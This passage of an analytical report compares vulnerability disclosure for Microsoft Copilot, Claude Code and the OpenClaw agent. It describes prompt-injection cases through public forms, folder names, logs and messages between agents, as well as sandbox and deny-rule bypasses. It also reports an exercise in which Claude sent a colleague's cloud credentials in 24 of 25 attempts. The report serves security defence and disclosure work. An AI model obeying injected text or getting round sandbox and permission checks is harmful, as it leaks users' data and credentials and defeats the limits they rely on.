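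Fixing EchoLeak completely would not have protected Copilot from other attacks of the same type. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Varonis described SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which combined prompt injection with conventional web flaws. If a victim clicked a prepared link, an attacker could obtain emails, files and one-time login codes, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak by then. It was correctly given its own CVE as a separate vulnerability, but a customer who saw only the two CVE entries could not tell how much the vulnerabilities had in common.

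Anyone who searches for CWE-1427, the code for prompt injection, will also miss EchoLeak. Microsoft first gave it CWE-77, the code for command injection, as the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows. By late February 2026, Microsoft had switched to CWE-74, the broader injection code that the LangChain flaw also has.

### Two later records with less detail

On 22 January 2026 Microsoft published records for two more leaks: CVE-2026-21520 in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, and CVE-2026-24307 in Microsoft 365 Copilot. By then Microsoft had been issuing CVEs for hosted services for a year and a half. Neither record gives customers more information than the EchoLeak entry did, and neither description mentions AI or prompts.

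| | CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | CVE-2026-21520 (ShareLeak) | CVE-2026-24307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Studio | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cause in the description | "Ai command injection" | None, only that information was exposed | Improper validation of input |
| Weakness code | CWE-74, originally CWE-77 | CWE-77 | CWE-1287 |
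| Victim must act | No | No | Yes |
| Affected version | "-" | "-" | "-" |

Capsule found the Copilot Studio flaw, which it calls ShareLeak. An attacker could type instructions into a public form, and an agent that read the form could then send private data to the attacker's server, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official copy of Microsoft's record, includes none of this. A company whose agents read public forms would have had good reason to review those agents, but it would have had to wait for Capsule's account in April to learn that forms were involved.

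The record is also easy to misread. Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January, a week before it published the CVE, yet vuln.today's *CVE-2026-21520* describes the flaw as having "no patch currently available". It recommends that companies check their access logs within 24 hours and restrict network access to Copilot Studio within a week. Checking the logs might be worthwhile, but Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that restricting access was meant to contain. The mistake may have come from seeing no fixed version in the record and assuming that there was no fix.

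CVE-2026-24307 is even harder to interpret. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has the same title as the EchoLeak record and describes the flaw only as Copilot not properly checking the type of some input. The severity score shows that the victim has to do something for the attack to work, but the record does not specify whether that means clicking on a link, opening a file or asking Copilot a question.

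Researchers do not agree on which attack the CVE record describes. Pustozerova and colleagues list it alongside EchoLeak, ShareLeak and CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, and identify it as Reprompt, an attack that Varonis published in January 2026. Reprompt needed one click on a link, which fits the record. But the record names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, while according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the flaw was first found in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot "are not affected".

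Pustozerova and colleagues' paper has a co-author at Microsoft's security response centre, which makes its identification somewhat more credible, although according to the paper its contributors do not necessarily endorse every part. Varonis, however, discovered Reprompt and had reason to know which product it had tested. The same weakness may have been present in both versions of Copilot, or the paper may have matched the wrong identifier to the attack. Microsoft's record is too brief to show which.

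## Claude Code: comparing a changelog with its security advisories

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Unlike Microsoft 365 Copilot, it runs on the user's own computer, so every release has a version number that an administrator can compare with a list of known flaws. Anthropic publishes a changelog, security advisories and CVEs for it, but the changelog and the advisories often cover different fixes, and one fix to an important security feature appeared in neither.

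Anyone who relies on the changelog has a lot to read. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counts 385 versions and 5,132 lines of changes between 2 April 2025 and 3 September 2026, or about five releases a week.

### How Claude Code limits what the model can do

Claude Code can read files, run commands and connect to the internet, so its harness has to restrict how the model uses these abilities. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the restrictions developed. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before editing files, running commands or using the network. Users can also set allow rules, which approve certain commands in advance, and deny rules, which forbid others. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, because the folder can contain settings that make Claude Code run commands automatically.

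Users soon stopped paying much attention to Claude Code's permission requests and approved about 93% of them. On 20 October 2025, Anthropic released a sandbox for the agent's shell commands. Sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder and reach only websites the user has permitted. Claude Code therefore needs to ask less often, and Anthropic found that permission requests fell by 84%. In its launch post, *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic describes the sandbox as safer and less disruptive than constant approval.

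In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like a routine request for help but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would reliably stop this kind of attack.

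### Flaws in the advisories but not in the changelog

Two of Claude Code's early advisories concern LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, which are flaws exploited through the model. In CVE-2025-55284, Claude Code treated too many commands as safe, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the context window, according to the advisory as reproduced by GitLab (2025). CVE-2025-54795 had the same requirement. Until version 1.0.20, a mistake in how Claude Code interpreted commands let an untrusted command run without confirmation.

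The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the first of these. Anthropic published the advisory in August 2025, after forcing everyone off versions older than 1.0.24, so an attacker who read it would have found few people still running the vulnerable software.

Other flaws did not involve the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had answered Claude Code's question about whether to trust a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file. Claude Code read the settings as it started, before asking the question, and ran the command. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it processed a project's settings.

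CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 both fit that description. The first let a project run code too early. The second let a malicious project obtain the user's API key, which gives whoever holds it access to Anthropic's paid services in the owner's name. Both are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, and a model that resisted every malicious prompt would not have prevented them.

The table compares six flaws, all fixed since September 2025, with Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). "No" in the changelog column means that no line for the version that fixed the flaw identifies it.

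| Flaw | What it allowed | Needed untrusted text in the context window | Fixed in | Changelog | Advisory | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Running a project's code before the user trusted it | No | 1.0.111 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVE-2025-64755 | Writing to any file despite a read-only check | Probably | 2.0.31 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVE-2026-25723 | Getting around limits on writing to files | Probably | 2.0.55 | No | Yes | Yes |
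| CVE-2025-66479 | Using the network from a sandbox set to block it | No | 2.0.55 | No | For a library only | For a library only |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Leaking API keys before the user trusted a project | No | 2.0.65 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second sandbox flaw | Connecting to a site the user had not permitted | No | 2.1.88 or 2.1.90 (disputed) | No | No | No |

An outsider would probably have needed prompt injection to exploit the two file-writing flaws, because Claude had to issue the command. The sandbox flaws did not require prompt injection, because any program running in the sandbox could exploit them, including a malicious code package the agent had installed.

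Four of the six flaws have an advisory and a CVE issued for Claude Code itself but no recognisable line in the changelog. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for claude-code in spack*, a list in a public database of software packages, rates the early execution of commands as high severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) includes CISA's assessment that the first file-writing flaw could give an attacker total control, though CISA knew of no exploitation. Version 1.0.111 fixed the early execution of commands, but its changelog entry lists only a check on model names and a fix for crashes.

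Version 2.0.55 fixed two of the flaws in the table, but its four-line changelog entry covers only a DNS setting, keyboard navigation, multiple-choice questions and file suggestions. One of the two flaws later got an advisory, which Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* lists as high severity. A developer who read the changelog on the day of release had no reason to think the update was urgent.

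A reasonable argument for saying little at first is that most installations could update themselves before attackers learned what to look for. Anthropic released version 2.0.31 on 31 October 2025, and the CVE for its file-writing flaw followed three weeks later. For the leak of API keys, the gap was about six weeks. The curl project, by contrast, published its fix and its advisory on the same day. Anthropic could still have added a line to the old changelog entry once the advisory was out, but the entries for 1.0.111, 2.0.31, 2.0.55 and 2.0.65 have no such line.

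The March 2026 changelog entry for version 2.1.84 also does not mention a security flaw. According to CVELogic, a vulnerability database, the flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 and let a malicious project skip the trust question by posing as one the user had already approved.

Anthropic has also published an advisory for a change as small as rewording a question. When Claude Code asked whether to trust a folder, the question originally did not make clear that answering yes would let it run files in the folder without asking again. GitLab lists the advisory without a CVE. The advisory was useful because users who had misunderstood the old question could reconsider which folders they had approved.

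*Anthropic Claude Code*, from stack.watch, counts 12 CVEs for Claude Code in 2025 and 17 more by about June 2026. Most of the repairs in the table are therefore not silent fixes, even though the changelog omits them. A security team that follows advisories would have learned about them eventually, but the handling of the two sandbox repairs is harder to defend.

### The first sandbox repair, recorded under a library's name

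The sandbox had two flaws that let commands reach forbidden sites. A setting meant to block all traffic instead allowed all of it, and the filter could treat a forbidden address as a permitted one.

GitHub user bendrucker reported the first flaw on 18 November 2025. Aonan Guan, a security researcher who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, independently reported it three days later. Anthropic fixed its sandbox-runtime library, which enforces the sandbox, and included the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 on 26 November, about eight days after the first report.

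The changelog entry for that release does not mention the sandbox repair. Its first line is about a separate setting, "proxy DNS resolution", which controls whether a proxy server looks up web addresses. The line describes a fix to that setting and includes instructions for turning it back on, but is easy to mistake for a vague notice of the sandbox repair.

Anthropic published an advisory and a CVE in early December, but both name only the library, sandbox-runtime. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives 0.0.16 as the library's fixed version. Someone who knew only that they had Claude Code 2.0.50 could not tell from this whether they were affected. A scanner might also have missed the library, because Anthropic distributed Claude Code at the time as bundled JavaScript, in which a library may not show up as a separate package.

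Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees*, an article for the technology news site The Register, that Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code too, and that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". The CVE Program's rule on shared code partly supports Anthropic, because it makes a second identifier for the same mistake questionable. But a CVE record can name more than one affected product, so Anthropic could have added Claude Code, with its own version range, to the existing record.

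The severity score may also have misled people. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 1.8 out of 10, which seems too low given its effect. Users who had configured the sandbox to allow no network access, probably because they had something to protect, instead had no network restriction at all.

### The second repair, and what Anthropic owed its users

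Guan later found the second flaw, which affected people who had used a wildcard to allow a group of addresses, such as every address belonging to one company. In May 2026 he published an account of it and criticised Anthropic for issuing no CVE, advisory or changelog entry. He says the flaw lasted about five and a half months, from the sandbox's release in October 2025 to Claude Code 2.1.90.

Anthropic disputes part of this, telling SecurityWeek that its own security team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the fix appeared in the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. A spokesperson told Lyons that anyone can view the code change. Claude Code updates itself by default,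 so most users would have received the fix automatically.

Despite the disagreement over the version number, a cautious administrator can require 2.1.90 or later, which is safe on both accounts. The changelog dates 2.1.90 to 1 April, one day after the release that Anthropic names. It has no entry for 2.1.88. Security Unlocked's *Mythos finds zero days. npm found three more* reports that this release accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, which might explain the missing entry. The entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 do not mention the sandbox.

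Guan told Lyons that he did not dispute Anthropic's timeline. He objected that users had set up a boundary and nobody told them it had failed. Someone without a sandbox knows they have no protection, Guan argued, but the "user with a broken sandbox thinks they do." He accepts that vendors can reasonably differ on whether to issue a CVE, but considers an advisory essential.

Guan has the stronger case on this point. The public code change shows that Anthropic did not hide the fix from researchers, but few users would see it. They would have to know that Claude Code contains this library, follow the library's code changes, and recognise that one of them was a security fix. An attacker looking for a new technique is more likely to make that effort. The change was also public for four days before the fixed version of Claude Code came out.

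Automatic updates also do not fully resolve Guan's complaint, because they fix the vulnerability without showing whether data has already leaked. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak. To follow that advice, users need to know the dates, the affected setting and what the sandboxed commands could reach. An advisory would normally include these details, which would have been useful even to people who updated on the first day.

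Guan also pointed out that the flaw would be most useful when combined with prompt injection, which could make the agent collect secrets that the flaw would then let it send out. He had already demonstrated prompt injection against several coding tools, including Claude Code Security Review. Anthropic's phishing exercise took place while the flaw was present. The exercise did not involve the flaw, but it led Anthropic to recommend network limits, which the flaw could defeat for some users.

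*Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw. That is only mildly reassuring, because until May the people best placed to check their logs did not know they had a reason to. When Thailand's national cybersecurity team warned users on 21 May, in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, it cited SecurityWeek because there was no advisory.

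Anthropic has published advisories for some other sandbox flaws in Claude Code. In February 2026 it issued one for an escape involving the agent's settings file, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in version 2.1.2. A later advisory, which GitLab reproduces, covers an escape that required a malicious project containing prompt injection, and links to release 2.1.163. Both advisories name Claude Code. Anthropic may have handled the other two flaws differently because the faulty code was in a separate library, but this would not explain why the second flaw got no advisory even for the library.

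### Security repairs that the changelog does list

Anthropic often describes security fixes in the changelog, sometimes in considerable detail. The entry for 1.0.120, from September 2025, describes a vulnerability that let commands bypass permission checks. The entry for 2.1.0, from January 2026, describes a flaw that could expose passwords and API keys in debug logs. The entry for 2.1.98, from April 2026, describes a way to bypass permission checks that could "lead to arbitrary code execution".

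Version 2.1.90, one of the two releases at the centre of the sandbox dispute, also contains a counterexample to that case. According to its changelog, Anthropic fixed a problem in which deny rules weakened when Claude Code could not interpret a command, so anyone who depended on deny rules could see that they had a reason to update.

It is less clear whether this line covers a flaw that the security company Adversa AI disclosed the next day. Its *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) explains that Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to unusually long chains of commands. Checking every part of a long chain had made the program freeze, so Anthropic's engineers set a limit and made Claude Code ask the user about anything longer. A person would rarely write such a chain, but a malicious project could cause the model to produce one. Adversa AI found the problem in the leaked source code,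 which also contained a newer, unreleased version of the check without this flaw.

The changelog line concerns PowerShell, a command tool used mainly on Windows, but Adversa AI reported a flaw in the code for Bash, which is more common on Mac and Linux. The two problems could share a cause, or Anthropic could have fixed the Bash flaw without listing it. A link from the changelog to an advisory would have let readers tell which.

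Adversa AI somewhat overstates the danger when it calls the failure silent. In Adversa's own test, Claude Code showed a message that the command had too many parts to check individually, with a prompt to approve or reject it. Still, a deny rule is supposed to block a command without a prompt. People who approve 93% of requests might well approve this one, and some automated set-ups have no user to answer the prompt.

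The wording of security fixes in the changelog also varies a good deal. The entry for version 2.1.113, from 17 April 2026, has 38 lines, three of which begin with "Security". One of these explains that permission to search for files no longer lets the agent delete files or run other programs. Another line, about commands that could run outside the sandbox without the user's approval, has no such label and appears between fixes for misattributed messages and a status message. The entry for 1.0.124, from September 2025, mentions a fix for a "security vulnerability" but does not explain what an attacker could have done. A team that searched for "security" would find some of these lines and miss others that were at least as important.

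### Why teams that pin a version bear the most risk

Many organisations turn off Claude Code's automatic updates and pin a version, which means they choose a release, test it and keep everyone on it until the next review. This protects them from updates that break something or contain malicious code, but it also leaves them with every flaw that Anthropic has fixed since that release.

*Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026) examines how quickly such flaws accumulate. Yossi Pik works for Backslash, which sells software for tracking AI coding agents inside companies, so it benefits if readers worry about old versions. The review covers every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and counts more than thirty security-relevant fixes, all taken from Anthropic's own changelog. Backslash reproduced several of the flaws on older versions in a laboratory. Pik knew of no public evidence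 that anyone had exploited them.

As in the sandbox cases, several of the repairs concern settings that administrators would have assumed were working but were not. Until version 2.1.162, a rule that forbade Claude Code to read certain files did not apply to its search tools, which could still return their contents. Until 2.1.154, a mistake in one entry of a company's policy on outside tools could disable the whole policy without a warning. Until 2.1.153, a helper agent could connect to an outside tool that the policy prohibited.

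Version 2.1.153 also fixed a leak that needed no attacker. Some companies route Claude Code's traffic through their own gateway to monitor it. Claude Code could send that gateway the user's personal login token instead of the gateway's own token, and many gateways log what they receive. Pik advises affected companies to search their logs and replace the tokens. Updating Claude Code would prevent new leaks but leave the old tokens in the logs.

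Once Anthropic publishes a fix, a team pinned to an older version is at a disadvantage, because attackers may learn from the changelog what was broken and in which version. An N-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has fixed but some users still have. Pik calls these cases "silent" N-days because the only notice a user gets may be one line in a long list. Anthropic released about 30 updates in May 2026, so even a team that reviewed its version every month could fall dozens of releases behind.

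Some people run old versions without choosing to. Claude Code does not update itself when installed through certain package managers, such as Homebrew, and a copy in a build server's disk image stays at the version it had when the image was made. A session left open for days keeps running the version it started with, even after the computer has downloaded a newer one.

Leaving repairs out of the changelog would not protect these users. Suppose a bank pinned version 2.1.87, released on 29 March 2026, and used a wildcard in its sandbox settings. In mid-April its security team reads the changelog to decide whether to update before the next scheduled review. The entry for 2.1.98 describes a flaw that could let an attacker run any code, so the team updates. The update also repairs the sandbox, but the team does not learn that the bank's network limit had been unreliable since October, so it does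 not check for leaked credentials. If the team had decided that the flaw described in the entry could not affect its developers, it might have waited for the scheduled review, leaving the sandbox broken until then.

Anthropic publishes advisories, and services such as stack.watch email subscribers about new CVEs, so Pik goes too far in describing the changelog as the only notice users get. But a team needs to follow both the changelog and the advisories, because it would have missed most of the flaws in the table above by reading only the changelog, and the second sandbox repair by reading only advisories. For now, that means someone has to read every changelog entry.

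Pik recommends that companies set a minimum version and keep an inventory of the version each developer runs. Backslash sells such an inventory, but setting a minimum version is sensible even without buying one, and companies can still pin versions. Pik also considers Claude Code's changelog more detailed than its competitors' changelogs, and warns that vendors with fewer published fixes may disclose less. Counting security lines in changelogs is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two products.

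By November 2026 the changelog page was tidier, but not necessarily easier to search for security repairs. Anthropic (2026) now groups the changes in longer releases by type and collapses long lists of bug fixes, so a reader has to open a list to see whether it contains a security repair. Other relevant changes are listed under "Changed". On 9 November, for example, Anthropic reported there that two commands for copying and moving files would now get the same checks even when the agent called them by their full path. This implies that the agent could previously avoid some checks by writing the command differently, but it is unclear from the entry whether an attacker could have used this.

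Updates can also loosen restrictions. According to the same day's entry, certain extensions, which Claude itself can write, will now use tools without a permission request, even if the user has set a rule that requires one. Deny rules and company policies still apply. A team that relies on permission requests would need to notice this change before updating and replace its rules with stricter ones.

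## OpenClaw: hundreds of advisories for one open-source agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its public security record is much larger than Claude Code's. Researchers filed 470 advisories against it in the eleven weeks from 31 January 2026, and the total reached 602 by mid-May. The code, the advisories, the changelog and the rules for accepting reports are all public, so outsiders can compare them.

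Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the agent in November 2025 as a weekend project named Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. By 15 February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like (Willison, 2026). In March it became the most-starred software project on GitHub. Li and colleagues found that the project had no security response team during its first weeks of rapid growth.

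A central program called the gateway receives each message, checks whether the sender is on a list of approved people and passes the message to the model. It also routes the model's tool calls to the parts of OpenClaw that carry them out. Users can add skills, whose instructions go into the context window at the start of a session.

### What the 470 advisories cover

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the 470 advisories in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. The advisories arrived in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 came between 1 March and 15 April.

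Their taxonomy has two axes, the part of OpenClaw an attacker can interact with and the stage of an attack at which that part is useful. Five of the six stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. These are getting in, running code, obtaining credentials, gaining more privileges and causing the final harm. Suwansathit and colleagues added a sixth, "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it chooses a harmful action.

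| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Authenticate connecting programs and limit what they may do | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming channels | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy engine | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
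| Container boundary | Confines tools to a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Connect to the operating system, the model provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the channel flaws repeat the same mistake. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, and each had its own code for checking senders. Among the 35 channel advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues analysed most closely, 13 involved identifying approved people by a name that someone else could take. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass as an approved contact by adopting that person's display name. On Telegram, a stranger could claim a username that an approved contact had given up. The developers had written an automated test to check that Telegram usernames worked for this purpose, and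 since the repair the same test has checked that they don't.

The command policy engine had a different weakness. It compared the text of a command with a list of permitted commands, but the shell that ran the command could interpret the same text differently. In late February the developers closed three such gaps, each with a separate repair. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell, so that the engine doesn't have to predict how a shell would interpret the command.

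Some flaws were more dangerous in combination. One let a tool call send the gateway's access token to an outside address. Another let anyone with that token rewrite the list of approved commands. Together they let an attacker go from the model's output to running any command on the user's computer. Each advisory's score covers only one flaw, so a user who read just one of these two could have underestimated the danger.

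These counts do not show how many of the flaws are LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, because the taxonomy sorts them by location. In one advisory on GitLab's OpenClaw list, an agent could send any file on the computer to a chat by naming the file in its reply. That attack needs the model's output, although the faulty code was in the part that handles attachments. Many other flaws on the list are conventional. For example, a confirmation window in the Mac app displayed only the first 240 characters of a message but passed on the whole message when the user clicked "Run".

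### Why 11 advisories about the context window matter

Several of the context-window flaws arose because OpenClaw copied outside text into the model's input without accounting for who could have written it. This text included Slack channel descriptions, the names of linked resources and parts of file paths. The developers had treated it as information, but a model can also read it as instructions.

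Suwansathit and colleagues think this small group matters more than its size suggests because the attack happens before any of OpenClaw's other checks. A manipulated model requests an ordinary tool call, and the policy engine cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted it. They conclude that a successful prompt injection can make the policy irrelevant. This is right about actions the policy permits, such as Maria's assistant sending an email, but too strong for forbidden actions, which the harness can refuse whatever the model requests.

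The 2.3% share is also a poor measure of how often prompt injection works against OpenClaw, because a researcher who made the agent obey a malicious email would not normally get an advisory for it.

### Prompt injection alone does not qualify

According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, the model is not a trusted party, and people should assume that injected content can manipulate it. Prompt injection therefore counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a security boundary, such as authentication, the tool policy, the sandbox or command approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists reports that show only prompt injection among those the project closes without action. A shorter version of OpenClaw's policy excludes prompt injection attacks without exception.

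The project has good reasons for this rule. Its developers don't control which models people connect to OpenClaw, and nobody knows how to make a model immune to malicious prompts, but the developers can control what a misled model can do. The project's trust model puts the sender's identity first, the scope of the agent's actions second and the language model last. The project describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

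OpenClaw has few boundaries by default. The sandbox is off, and the agent can run commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. The project describes the lack of approval prompts as an intentional choice for a single trusted user, and explains how to set stricter limits.

Suppose Maria installed OpenClaw with these defaults, and the hidden text in her morning's mail made it send the payroll file to a stranger. The policy would not count this as a vulnerability, because the agent had permission to do everything it did. If she had turned on the sandbox and the attack had escaped from it, the project would accept a report, publish an advisory and name the version that fixes the flaw. The firm's loss could be the same in both cases. A product with fewer restrictions can have fewer recorded vulnerabilities, because there are fewer restrictions to break.

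The policy also excludes reports of plugins acting maliciously after a trusted user installs them. The many malicious skills on ClawHub, the project's add-on marketplace, therefore do not in themselves count as flaws in OpenClaw.

### Three advisories, from the flaw to the release

Three advisories show how the project applied these principles. Each concerns text or actions that pass through a model, but each has a different CWE code, and none has the code for prompt injection. GitHub gives each advisory an identifier that begins with GHSA.

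| Advisory | What an attacker could affect | Severity | CWE code | Fixed in | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4 | The system prompt, through a folder's name | High (8.6) | CWE-77, command injection | 2026.2.15 | CVE-2026-27001 |
| GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm | Logs that a model might read later | Low (3.1) | CWE-117, unsafe text in logs | 2026.2.13 | None listed |
| GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr | Protected settings, through the model | High | CWE-862, missing authorisation | 2026.4.23 | CVE-2026-45006 |

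OpenClaw showed the model which folder it was working in by copying the folder's name into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible formatting characters. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes how an attacker who got OpenClaw to run in a specially named folder could use these characters to break up the prompt and add instructions, which might lead the agent to misuse a tool or disclose private information.

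The developers changed OpenClaw to remove those characters before the name reaches the model. They released the fix in version 2026.2.15 on 16 February, according to OpenClaw's *chore(release): update appcast for 2026.2.15*. The advisory appeared on 18 February, and the CVE record, which OSV reproduces, followed a day later.

In the release notes, OpenClaw says it now cleans folder paths "to prevent instruction injection via malicious directory names", and thanks the person who reported the problem. A user could recognise this as a security fix, unlike most of the Claude Code fixes compared earlier. But the entry gives neither the severity nor the advisory's identifier. In the earlier notes for version 2026.2.1, OpenClaw cites an identifier for a flaw that let an attacker run programs, while several other lines have only the label "Security".

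This advisory does not fit the security policy very well. It describes prompt injection without identifying a boundary that the attack would cross, yet the project published it with a high severity. The developers may have accepted it because the flaw had a definite cause in their own code. The fix only prevents a folder name from being mistaken for a separate part of the prompt. The model still reads the name, and even ordinary words can influence a model.

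When a program tried to connect to the gateway and the connection closed early, OpenClaw recorded some of the details the program had sent about itself, without limiting their length or cleaning them. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore write text into the log without logging in, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026).

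Nothing more happens unless a model reads the log. A user whose agent keeps crashing might ask an AI assistant, which could be another company's product, to find out why, and the stranger's text would then be in that assistant's context window. The low severity reflects how much has to go right for the attacker, but it also depends on how often people give logs to models, and they are doing so more often.

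GitLab lists version 2026.2.13 as the fix and links to the release and the code change. The advisory recommends only upgrading, which keeps new text of this kind out of the log but would not remove text already there. A user might therefore want to delete old logs rather than show them to an assistant.

OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model change the gateway's configuration. Some settings control security, such as which commands may run or where credentials go, so the developers kept a denylist of settings the model could not change. They maintained the list by hand, and new features introduced sensitive settings that were not on it, so the model could change those. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a manipulated model could weaken the agent's protections in ways that survived a restart.

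The developers had already tried to repair this guard in version 2026.4.20, when they extended the list and closed two ways around it, according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). In version 2026.4.23 they replaced the denylist with an allowlist of the few settings that the model may change, so a new setting is protected even if nobody remembers to list it. The title of the code change includes the words "fail closed", a programmer's term for refusing whatever the rules do not expressly permit.

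GitHub published the first of these two advisories in its database on or around 25 April and the second on 5 May. The CVE record for the second, OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.23* (2026), dates from 11 May. Someone who read the first advisory and installed exactly the version it named would have gone about ten days without being told that the guard had known gaps.

### What follows from not trusting the model

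OSV rates the flaw in the owner-only configuration tool as high severity because the model uses the owner's access without being the owner. In most software, a flaw in an owner-only function is not very serious, since the owner could do the same harm openly. A harness that follows OSV's reasoning has to check whether a request came from the person or the model, even if both use the same account.

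This also makes such flaws easier to record. The developers assume that a model might obey an attacker, so they did not need to show that a particular model would, or how often. As with the LlamaIndex repair, the advisory can therefore name a version in which the flaw is fixed whichever model the user connects.

The principle does not determine how serious a flaw is. The project rated the earlier flaw in the same guard as medium severity because an outsider could not use it to take over the gateway directly. It rated the later flaw as high because the guard was the explicit barrier between the model and the owner. Both reasons apply to both flaws, so the ratings alone don't show how much the danger differed.

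OpenClaw has also become less convenient, because users can no longer ask it to change most of its own settings. People use agents partly so that they can ask for things in plain language.

Some fixes still depend on the model's behavior. OpenClaw lets one agent send a message to another, and it used to store that message as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who had misled one agent could give orders to the next. The developers added a record of where each message came from and a short label that the receiving model can read. Suwansathit and colleagues note that this gives the model a signal it can act on. The model can still ignore that signal, and models do not follow such labels reliably.

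Suwansathit and colleagues would go further and label the origin of every passage in the context window, so the harness could consider it before permitting a tool call. That would help in simple cases. For example, if a session contains a stranger's email, the harness could require confirmation before sending any file. A finer rule would be harder to enforce, because the labels show where each passage came from but not which passages led the model to request the call.

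### A source-code audit that started with 602 advisories

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used OpenClaw's advisories to test whether automatic tools could find such flaws in the code. They collected all 602 advisories the project had published by 15 May 2026. They excluded 130 because they could not trace the code change that fixed the flaw, often because the database they relied on was out of date. They excluded another 26 because the fix changed only files that their tools could not analyse, such as documentation. The remaining 446 form a benchmark called OpenClawBench.

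Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common types were failures to enforce permissions (77 advisories), escapes from a permitted folder (31) and command injection (30).

The researchers tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They then wrote extra rules for agents, such as one that catches a folder path inserted into a system prompt without being cleaned. They based the rules on the 229 advisories published before April and tested them on the 217 published later, which they had not seen when they wrote the rules.

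| Scanner | Flaws detected with standard rules | Flaws detected with the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The results were similar on the older advisories, so the rules had not merely been fitted to them. But the definition of a detection was generous. A scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else. Rules that produce many warnings will sometimes get credit by luck.

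With the added rules, the two scanners raised 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on the full OpenClaw code from June 2026. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each scanner and judged only three in each sample correct, or 12%. The samples are small, so the true rate could be quite different, but a maintainer would clearly have to discard many false alarms. The broadest rules produced the most warnings, and none of their sampled warnings were judged correct.

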